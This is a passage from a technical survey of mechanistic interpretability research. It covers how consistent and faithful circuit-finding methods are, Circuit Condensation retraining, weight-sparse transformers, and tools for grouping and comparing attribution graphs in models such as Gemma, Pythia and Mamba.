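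Some of the coarse result follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers, and a prompt's circuit contains about 24 of them. Under integrated gradients, nearly all of those 24 were MLP layers, and the model has only 26 MLP layers. Any two sets of 24 chosen from 26 share at least 22, so these circuits had to be similar whatever the task. Ablating nearly every MLP layer would also damage almost any behaviour. A random control with the same number of MLP layers can't be built from outside the circuit, because only two remain there.

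The scoring method affected which circuit was found more than the task did. The coarse circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23% on average. When Li and Subramani used integrated gradients for two different tasks, the circuits overlapped by 56%.

Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean the model handles each prompt in its own way. In another experiment on the Mary and John task, Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B as units, and 256 features appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, and a drop of 12 makes the name about 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to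 prompt.

We would expect this from a single mechanism that copies names, because it has to handle a different name each time. A search for features common to many retractions could similarly find the features for the phrasing of a retraction but miss those that represent the particular error.

### Different edges for the same copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits do different things. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same public text. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target word next.

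The researchers kept the task the same but drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text, with a control that mixed the bands as a fifth condition. They ran the search three times in each condition, drawing new words each time, which gave 15 circuits per model. Their search method, ACDC, patches edges one at a time and removes those that barely change the output.

| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
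|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by only 1 to 3 percentage points less than circuits from repeated searches in the same band. In the largest model, even searches in the same band shared little more than a third of their edges, though this is far above the 1.4% or so expected from two random sets of the same size. Circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own, and Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits implement the same computation.

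Taking only the edges common to every circuit can be misleading. In the largest model, edges found in all five conditions achieved just 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding those found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap.

Interchangeable edges could explain this. Suppose either of two edges can perform the same function and each search keeps one of them at random. The chance that five searches all keep the same one is 1 in 16, so the strict intersection will usually contain neither. A majority rule will always keep one, because one of the two must appear in at least three of the five searches. With a hundred interchangeable edges, even the majority rule would probably keep none. A lack of recurring edges is therefore weak evidence against a shared mechanism when attribution is spread over many edges.

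The function of the shared parts also supports the case for a single mechanism. Transformers are known to copy sequences in two steps. Some heads mark each token with information about the one before it, and later induction heads use these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the answer were among the parts shared by all five conditions.

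In another test, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the model gave the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because by the later layers the copied vector may already contain the answer, and two different mechanisms could write their answers in the same form.

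The circuits are also less interchangeable than they appear from the averages. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands were 92.1% accurate on higher-frequency words, while circuits from the higher bands were only 71.7% accurate on lower-frequency words. The researchers attribute this difference to size, since the lower-frequency circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the higher-frequency ones. If so, the smaller circuits are incomplete versions of the same mechanism. The asymmetry did not appear in a subject–verb agreement task, where circuits again differed in structure but mostly transferred between bands.

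The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The circuits for the two cues differed in both structure and function, as expected.

Given these results, the 4% consistency of Li and Subramani's neuron circuits shows only that different neurons score highly on different prompts. A transfer test would be needed to show whether those neurons perform different functions. The coarse circuits have the opposite problem, because those for addition and science questions can share most of their MLP layers without using the same method. The amount of overlap alone therefore can't establish whether two circuits use the same mechanism.

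Bayat Makou and colleagues add that testing whole components can hide the differences between circuits. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components, including edges the search rejected. When the researchers did this with the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points, which made a seriously incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

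Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, report a case that seems harder to explain with a single mechanism. They studied Mamba models, which carry a compressed running state through the text instead of attending to all earlier tokens. A gate controls how strongly each token changes this state. In Mamba-2, channels are grouped into heads, and the channels in each head share one gate. Some gates open unusually wide at boundaries such as the start of a text or a new line.

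Jiang and Zhang selected two sets of heads. Set A contained heads whose gates responded specifically to the start of a text, and set B contained the heads with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the sets shared 13 of 254 heads. Each set is about 5% of all heads, so 13 is almost exactly the overlap expected by chance.

They then ablated each set and measured how much more the prediction loss rose, in nats, than when they ablated random heads. Each extra nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7 on average.

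| Model and tokens predicted | Set A | Set B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, new line | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, new line | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

A negative value means ablating the heads did less damage than ablating random ones. In every row, at least one set still had a clear effect without the shared heads, so the shared heads can't account for all of the effects. But they matter a great deal in some rows. For tokens at the start of a text in the 2.7B model, for example, set B had no clear effect without them.

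Jiang and Zhang conclude that neither set is the unique location of the effect. Ablating either set did substantial damage, which fits two parts of one larger mechanism better than two alternative circuits. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the account from Bayat Makou and colleagues, although Jiang and Zhang did not test whether either set is sufficient.

The signal that identified set A also contributed little to the set's effect. Disturbing these heads' gates changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A unit's activity can therefore help researchers find an important component even if the component doesn't affect the output through that activity.

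The mismatch was specific to Mamba-2. In the older Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate, disturbing the gates of the selected channels raised the loss substantially at the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing a gate across channels spreads the work over overlapping sets of heads, but the models also differ in other ways.

### Edges that survive every pruning setting

A circuit can change even when the prompt, the scores and the units stay the same, because the researcher also chooses how heavily to prune. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes a single attribution graph under several settings and gives each edge a stability score, the fraction of settings in which it survives:

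$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep edge } e}{\text{number of settings}}$$

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh labels edges that survive at least half the settings "contingent" and the rest "noise".

If the settings run from lenient to strict, and each keeps a subset of the edges kept by the one before it, the consensus is just the result of the strictest setting. Parekh avoids this by varying the node and edge thresholds in opposite directions. One setting might keep few nodes but most of the edges between them, while another keeps many nodes but fewer edges.

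Parekh tried nine such settings on short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma 2 2B and 20 for Llama 3.2 1B. On average, the circuits from two settings overlapped by only 33% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Two researchers using different settings could therefore start with the same graph and publish mostly different circuits.

The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than all the surviving edges combined, and Parekh reports that they retained 81% of the influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. These percentages are hard to interpret because Parekh's definition of influence retained, the chosen edges' share of all absolute edge weight, does not fit another result. By that definition, random selections of the same size should almost never do as well as the consensus, but the consensus beat them on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts.

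Activation patching gives a clearer measure. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the consensus nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Patching the consensus nodes moved the output 57% as far as patching every node that had survived at least one setting. Patching the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far. The consensus nodes are important, but much of the effect depends on nodes outside the consensus.

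The stability score also favours edges with large contributions. In a test with 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that survived only one. Suppose a thousand edges contribute almost equally, and each setting keeps the largest 200 to 800 of them. The top 200 become the consensus and the bottom 200 never survive, though they hardly differ in size. In a broad graph, "noise" may therefore mean only that an edge is small. The score also does not measure whether an edge would reappear with another prompt or another transcoder.

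### How relevance propagation assigns credit

Changing the units can alter a circuit more than changing any pruning setting. Arora and colleagues found a 200-neuron circuit for subject–verb agreement, and they argue from it that circuits can be sparse without a learned dictionary of features. They scored neurons with relevance propagation, which changes how gradients pass through the nonlinear parts of a model.

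Like integrated gradients, it gives credit to a neuron whose output has levelled off. It replaces the local slope of a nonlinear function $f$ with the ratio of its output to its input:

$$f(u) \;\to\; u \cdot \left[\frac{f(u)}{u}\right]_{\text{fixed}}$$

The forward value doesn't change, but the backward pass treats the bracket as a constant. In the earlier example of a metric that levels off at 1, an activation of 5 gives a ratio of 0.2. This equals the average gradient, because for any smooth function with $f(0) = 0$, the average gradient from 0 to $u$ is $f(u)/u$. For a single neuron, the rule therefore gives the same result as integrated gradients from zero, but needs only one backward pass.

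The MLPs of many current models also multiply two signals. If the signals are 2 and 5, the output is 10. Multiplying each signal by its gradient credits each with 10, for a total of 20, which is twice the output. Relevance propagation halves each share to 5 so that the credit sums to the output.

Like an attribution graph, the method holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed, so it also misses changes in attention. With all these replacements, the backward pass is linear. To compare two prompts, Li and Subramani multiply the difference in a unit's activation by this modified gradient.

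But splitting a product equally is only a convention, and removing either signal in the example would eliminate the whole 10. Credit can therefore add up correctly without matching the effect of an ablation. In Li and Subramani's tests, relevance propagation and integrated gradients gave neuron circuits with similar necessity and specificity, so the method's advantage on subject–verb agreement may not hold for every task.

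### Neurons and features as units

Neurons are parts of the original model, so unlike transcoder features, they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Features are usually easier to interpret, but they depend on the dictionary that produced them.

Li and Subramani compared features with neurons in Gemma 2 2B, although their features came from sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. Consistency averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were nearly identical, at 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Features were therefore still inconsistent, even though sparse dictionaries are supposed to separate the functions that neurons mix together.

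The feature circuits were about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, averaging 226 units against 2,242, but this was largely because of how the comparison was set up. The top 10% of neurons on each prompt came from all 239,616 in the model, which gave about 24,000. The top 10% of features came only from those whose activation differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, which left between about 1,100 and 3,100. The features also left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and this error stayed in place during ablations.

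Sparsity and consistency are separate properties. A few hundred neurons may be enough for subject–verb agreement even if the highest-scoring neurons on another task change with every prompt.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares neurons and features on a behaviour researchers had already traced. GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that work together to do this. These neurons suppress years before the starting year and favour later ones, so the years they promote change with the starting year.

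Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and built a graph for the 1711 prompt. It then varied the starting year and measured how each influential feature affected the logits of all possible final years. The strongest feature for the answer "18" promoted large years, especially those above 60, but its effect did not clearly depend on the starting year. For example, it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted final years from about 10 to 30. Goodfire also found features for whether a number is odd or even, which the earlier account did not include.

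The two descriptions could still be compatible. A comparison that one neuron computes over a wide range of years could appear in the transcoder as many features, each covering a narrow range. If ten features each handled one decade of starting years, only one would be active on each prompt. Every graph would look narrow, but the features would differ between graphs, so the complete list would look broad. The neuron would appear in every graph.

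Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose what to examine. Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, which favours those that respond to years near 11, while the earlier study combined results from many prompts. Goodfire also picked the clearest features by hand, and its transcoder-based replacement model matched GPT-2's next token only 59% of the time. The neuron analysis may have missed the odd and even features, or the transcoder may have created them. Intervening in the original model on the directions these features write to would help decide between the two explanations.

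### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Better units and repeated searches help little if the final score ranks the wrong circuit higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then used 100 other prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, on the greater-than task, a valid later year. A pair is misranked when the more faithful circuit does worse on this second test.

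They ran four search methods on four tasks in pretrained models, including the "Mary and John" and "greater-than" tasks. When they replaced excluded signals with values from other prompts, ranking by faithfulness put between 13.2% and 24.4% of circuit pairs in the wrong order, depending on the method. An uninformative score would misrank about half of untied pairs, so faithfulness was still a useful guide. The wrongly preferred circuits were on average only 1 or 2 percentage points worse, or about one or two test prompts.

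Misrankings were much more serious when faithfulness was measured with zeros as replacements but the second test still used values from other prompts. Among altered versions of the known greater-than circuit, faithfulness ranked the worse one higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. A circuit can evidently work well with one kind of replacement and badly with another.

Geng and colleagues attribute this to context distortion, meaning that the parts left in a circuit receive inputs they would not receive in the full model. To test this, they restored some of the original signals outside both circuits for 100 misranked pairs. For 96 pairs, they found a set of restored signals that corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

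This supports their explanation, but the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and every pair started with the wrong ranking. Any change that reshuffled close scores would have corrected some of the rankings. Applying the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs would show how often they make a ranking worse.

A good score is also weaker evidence of a recovered mechanism than the misranking rates suggest. Both measures test a circuit's output after the researchers replace signals outside it. A circuit could do well on both and still work differently from the full model, as the three-edge path for Mary and John probably does. The researchers therefore also used InterpBench, a set of small models trained to contain known mechanisms. On one of its tasks, zero replacement ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered version, with an average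 loss of 61 points.

In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which lets researchers compare methods for finding circuits or causal variables on the same tasks and paired prompts. A causal variable is a quantity in a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The aim is to find where the model represents that quantity.

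MIB ranks methods on its own tasks, but the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a version of integrated gradients performs best on average on MIB. On their copying task, circuits from integrated gradients recovered 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

A high score for faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is consistent, specific or unique. Researchers can test for these properties with the materials used to measure faithfulness, as Li and Subramani did with MIB prompts for four of their six tasks. All four require a single short answer, so success on them is weak evidence of how well a method would explain a model that gives an answer and then retracts it.

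## Training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer parts

A search for a small circuit can fail because the behaviour needs many parts, or because the model happens to use many parts for something a few could do. Retraining the model can distinguish between these explanations. If the retrained model performs the behaviour with a small circuit and keeps its other abilities, the behaviour did not need as many parts as the original model used.

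A compact circuit found in the retrained model may not describe the original. For example, if a hundred units each contribute 0.1 to a decision that needs a total of 4, training could raise one unit's contribution to 10 and reduce the others to zero without changing the decision. The retrained model would then need only that one unit, but an accurate attribution graph of the original model would still show a hundred.

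### Cutting and retraining in rounds

Senthil Kumar developed Circuit Condensation to concentrate a chosen behaviour in fewer edges. The model's own weights stay fixed, and all the learning takes place in a low-rank adapter, a set of extra weights about 1–2% the size of the model. An open edge carries its normal signal, and a closed edge carries the signal from a corrupted prompt. The aim is

$$\min_{z,\,\theta} \lVert z \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acc}(z,\theta) \ge \text{acc}_{\text{full}} - 0.05, \qquad \rho(\theta) \le 1.05$$

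where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of open edges, $\theta$ is the adapter's weights and acc is accuracy on the behaviour. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and $\rho$ is the adapted model's perplexity on a mixed set of prompts divided by the original model's.

The method closes edges in rounds because there are far too many combinations to try them all. In each round, it scores every open edge with integrated gradients and closes the lowest-scoring 30%. It then trains the adapter for up to 500 steps to make the remaining circuit reproduce the original model's output probabilities. Training on the correct answers instead could let the adapter relearn the task by a new route. Matching the probabilities makes this less likely, though it still constrains only the output.

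The method then checks the result on held-out prompts. The circuit and the adapted model with every edge open must both stay within 5 percentage points of full accuracy, and the adapted model must also meet the perplexity limit with every edge open. If every check passes, the method keeps the cut and rescores the remaining edges; otherwise it restores the previous state and halves the cut. With 1,000 open edges and repeated failures, it would try to close 300, then 150, then 75, and finally 50, the smallest cut allowed. It returns the smallest circuit that passed.

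### How far the circuits shrank

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The behaviours were the Mary and John task, subject–verb agreement, completing Python documentation, and an induction task. In the induction task, the prompt contains the same pair of words four times, then the first word again, and the model has to supply the second.

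The table compares each condensed circuit with the circuit that a standard integrated-gradients search found in the unmodified model under the same accuracy tolerance. The last three columns give accuracy with all edges open, with the condensed circuit removed, and with the same number of random edges removed.

| Behaviour | Average reduction | Edges, smallest to largest model result | All edges | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
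|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 17.7× | 4–169 | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Agreement | 5.1× | 125–1,054 | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Induction | 18.2× | 3–404 | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Python documentation | 2.7× | 3–1,877 | 100% | 0% | 97% |

The condensed circuit was smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same rounds without retraining gave circuits 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from a better search.

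These sizes are not the smallest possible. For Python documentation in Qwen3-0.6B, the method stopped at 1,877 edges, although the standard search had already found a circuit of 798 in the unmodified model. Pruning for this behaviour usually stopped because it reached the perplexity limit, while accuracy was still perfect. Senthil Kumar also tried training the adapter and the choice of edges together instead of in rounds. This approach found no valid circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations, but for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small it found one with 5 edges, compared with 58 when working in rounds. Failure to condense a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it needs many edges.

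A circuit with few edges can still involve a lot of computation. Each MLP counts as a single component, so a circuit with three edges can include thousands of neurons, and the adapter can change what they compute. The results show that a few connections between components can be enough, but not that a few neurons or features would be.

### Controls and side effects

The order of the cuts matters. When Senthil Kumar closed edges in random order, the final circuits were typically 50 times larger than the condensed ones. When he closed the highest-scoring edges first, no cut passed the checks. The adapter therefore can't concentrate a behaviour in whatever edges remain, at least with the training it receives in each round.

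Another control retrained the adapter with every edge open. The participation ratio of the edge scores ended at 0.99 of its starting value. Senthil Kumar concludes that retraining alone doesn't concentrate attribution, but this control is weak because a new adapter has no effect on the model. With every edge open, the output already matches the original, so there is almost nothing to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers is a better comparison. It reduced the participation ratio to 0.76 of its starting value and roughly halved the size of the circuits, but it raised perplexity by 37%.

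After concentrating one behaviour in fewer parts, Senthil Kumar ran the standard search on all four behaviours. The circuit for the chosen behaviour had typically shrunk by a factor of 2 to 16, while the circuits for the other three stayed the same size.

Condensation made the models worse at predicting general text. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles that the method never used, rose by 9% in the median case and by about 70% in the worst. On another test, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 points. The built-in check did not detect much of this decline, perhaps because half of its 320 prompts resembled the Mary and John task or Python documentation. Accuracy also fell on harder versions of the Mary and John prompts in three of the four model families. Some of the parts that the behaviour no longer used may have helped the model with inputs that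 the main test did not include.

### How well a condensed circuit describes the original

Condensation mostly keeps edges that already mattered. In the median case, the circuit from the standard search contained 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of random edges. The condensed circuits also gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts.

In GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit for the Mary and John task used 24 heads, 17 of which belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues described. It left out nine of the heads in their circuit, including three of the eight backup heads, so it is a poor guide to how the original model would respond to damage.

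The condensed circuit also fits the textbook account better than the original model does. Senthil Kumar changed the signal from the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. The answer changed as the account predicts in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the original model, where other paths can offset the intervention. A researcher who studied only the condensed circuit would overestimate how much the original model relies on this step.

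### Models trained with mostly zero weights

Condensation targets one behaviour in a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained whole models to have few connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, which makes it less likely that a concept will be spread across many neurons.

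The models learned from Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall prediction loss. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's output to the end of the string.

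Part of the 16-fold reduction may come from how Gao and colleagues count edges. They define an edge as a nonzero weight between two nodes. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have 15. The circuits are still easier to read, but the reduction doesn't mean that the sparse model uses 16 times fewer neurons.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser worsened the prediction loss, and models were hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Spreading a behaviour across many parts may therefore be unnecessary for a single task but useful for fitting many tasks into a model that uses a practical amount of computation. Even the sparse models spread some concepts over several nodes on harder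 tasks.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the claim that sparse training makes models easier to interpret. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models.

There is some evidence that the sparse circuits resemble those in dense models. One sparse circuit decides whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models also use some kind of average, but a shared error is only indirect evidence of a shared circuit.

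Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two models' internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

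### A grammar circuit that shrank during ordinary training

A circuit can also shrink during training that isn't designed to shrink it. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M that started from different random weights. A typical prompt was "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", not "are".

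They measured how strongly a model prefers the right verb by a gap $G$, the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. To test whether a group of units $C$ is sufficient, they copied its activations from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and calculated

$$\text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G - G_{\text{copied}}}{G - G_{\text{opposite}}}$$

where $G_{\text{opposite}}$ is the same gap when the model reads the other sentence. For necessity, they used mean ablation and measured the fraction of the gap that disappeared. At each stage of training, they estimated how many of the top-ranked neurons at the subject were needed for both scores to reach 50%.

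| Training step, Pythia-1B | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |

The model was already 99% accurate at step 2,000 and was 94.8% accurate at the end, so nearly all the shrinking happened after it had learned the task. The circuits in eight of the ten smaller models shrank similarly, from between 345 and 766 neurons to between 6 and 58. The other two models had sudden setbacks in training, and their circuits grew again, one of them from 35 neurons to 255.

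These counts depend on how the scoring method ranks neurons. If the method were less accurate early in training, it would take more neurons to reach 50% even if the mechanism were no broader. Yao and colleagues found the same trend with another version of the method, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The counts also cover only neurons at the subject. The heads that carry the information to the verb changed too, and in Pythia-1B a head in layer 13 replaced two in layer 15.

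For the final Pythia-1B model, the researchers built a circuit by hand from 18 neurons and that one head. The average gap was 3.48 normally and −3.48 with the opposite subject. Copying the circuit's activations from the opposite-subject runs into the normal ones moved the gap from 3.48 to −2.29. That is 83% of the full change of 6.96, so the circuit was 83% sufficient. It was also 78% necessary. Using the same head with every MLP neuron in the layers and positions they considered raised sufficiency only to 88% and necessity only to 83%.

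The circuit worked about as well on sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed when the researchers added an adverb before the verb. They don't consider it the complete mechanism, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about the subject. The circuit comes from an ordinary model that nobody retrained to be compact, so in this case a small set of units describes most of what the model does. The results also show that a behaviour spread across many parts at one point in training may later concentrate in fewer.

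### A test for answer revision

None of these studies tested answer revision, and success on grammar or names doesn't show that revision can be condensed.

A researcher could apply Circuit Condensation separately to the pause, the verdict on the earlier answer and the choice of a new answer. The method needs pairs of prompts with the same form but different correct outputs. For the verdict, one prompt could contain an arithmetic error and the other the correct result. Such pairs are harder to make for an unprompted "Wait".

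If the behaviour is spread across many units because they are interchangeable, retraining should be able to shrink the circuit a lot, and the小 circuit should still detect kinds of error that were absent from the retraining data. If different paths detect different kinds of error, a circuit condensed on arithmetic should miss a wrong capital city. Testing only on more arithmetic would not distinguish these cases, because retraining could preserve the one path that detects arithmetic errors and discard the rest.

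The capability check would also have to measure more than perplexity. Ma and colleagues found that training a model to resist pressure can make it less likely to accept evidence. A condensed model should therefore still keep correct answers under pressure, fix wrong ones when given evidence, and solve problems that need no revision. Without these checks, a model that always retracts its answer could look like a success.

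Reinforcement learning may complicate the experiment, because many reasoning models learn to revise their answers through it. Senthil Kumar cites work by Honglin Zhang and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning spreads attribution more widely. His own reinforcement learning runs were inconclusive, because the models' sampled answers almost never or almost always earned the reward. Measuring a revision circuit at several points during reasoning training, as Yao and colleagues did for grammar, would show whether it spreads, shrinks or does both in turn.

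## Methods that summarise a whole graph

A graph with hundreds of small contributions can still be useful if a researcher merges its nodes, compares it with another graph or reduces it to a few statistics. None of these approaches needs a short path from prompt to output. However, a statistic may predict that an answer is wrong without explaining how the model arrived at it.

### Grouping features by how they respond

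Reading an attribution graph by hand can take an experienced person about two hours. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replace much of this work with fixed rules. They used Gemma 2 2B, where the graph for a short factual prompt usually has 600 to 5,000 features.

A language model first writes four or five probe prompts that resemble the original but vary its content. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one probe is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method then records which token activates each feature most strongly in each probe. One feature was most active on "is" in the original prompt. In the probes it was also most active on "the" and "as", both followed by "capital", so the method labels it as a feature that promotes "capital" rather than one that detects "is".

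The rules give each feature one of four roles. A feature can detect a particular word, respond to a family of related words, represent a relation across much of the prompt, or promote a word that is about to appear. The method merges features that share a role and a name, so all the features that promote "Austin" become one node.

For the Dallas prompt, the automatic method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, which carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output. A hand-labelled version, with only 21 features in five groups, carried 30%. The automatic groups therefore left out nearly half of the influence, despite containing about 22 times as many features as the manual ones.

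Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. In one case they suppressed the groups for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota, and the model's answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. They compared the groups with random features from the same layers, and with the most influential features in the graph, matched for total influence. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended answer.

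| Type of fact | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of characters | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The last column matters most for broad graphs. Changing the most influential features rarely redirected the answer, while changing groups of features that share a function often did. Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" features also helped determine the output, though they had only a modest share of the influence.

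The success rates were measured under favourable conditions. For each pair of answers, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a suitable strength and kept the best result. They did the same for the controls, so the comparison is fair.

Measuring only whether the original answer weakened would have been misleading. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed that answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended answer.

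### What a group can hide

ADAG, which Aryaman Arora and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead groups components by their connections. According to *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026), the method measures how strongly each component depends on every input token and how that component affects the output logits. It clusters components with similar profiles, and a language model writes and scores a label for each cluster. Friedman and Song object that the labels still depend on a language model's judgement.

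Each way of grouping can hide a different part of the mechanism. Suppose two features promote the word "wrong", but one responds to arithmetic mistakes and the other to a user's objection. Probe prompting could merge them because they promote the same word, particularly if none of the probes contained an objection. ADAG would be more likely to separate them because they depend on different parts of the input.

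ADAG has more difficulty with parallel copies. If two separate chains lead from "Dallas" to "Austin", their components may have almost identical profiles. Merging them would make the graph easier to read but hide that either chain might be enough on its own. ADAG could even merge successive steps of one chain, since a Texas feature and a later Austin feature may both depend on "Dallas" and promote "Austin".

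Opposing effects can also cancel inside a group. Reporting the sum of the absolute contributions alongside the net total would reveal this.

It is unclear how well probe prompting would work on answer revision. Birardi and Paulo tested it on only one model, using only two-step factual questions. They also tuned the thresholds in their rules on a few pilot graphs and did not measure how much the groups depend on those thresholds.

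### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

Friedman and Song reduce the number of features to examine by changing one fact in the model and seeing what changes in the graph. In their main example, they edited Gemma 2 2B so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They used MEMIT, which replaces a stored fact by altering the weights of several MLP layers. They then built graphs of the original and edited models for the same prompt, using the same cross-layer transcoder so that the features would correspond.

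For a feature $n$ with activation $a_n$, the relative change is

$$\delta_n = \frac{a_n^{\text{edited}} - a_n^{\text{original}}}{\max\left(a_n^{\text{edited}},\, a_n^{\text{original}}\right)}$$

The relative change is 1 for a feature that goes from 0 to 4, −1 for one that goes from 4 to 0, and 0.2 for one that goes from 4 to 5. Friedman and Song rank the features by multiplying the size of this change by the change in the feature's influence on the answer. They measure influence on "Paris" in the original graph and on "Rome" in the edited one.

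The top-ranked features were easy to recognise. Those that disappeared included one active on "Louvre Museum in Paris" and another for the French Revolution. Those that appeared included features for Rome, Roman mythology and the papacy.

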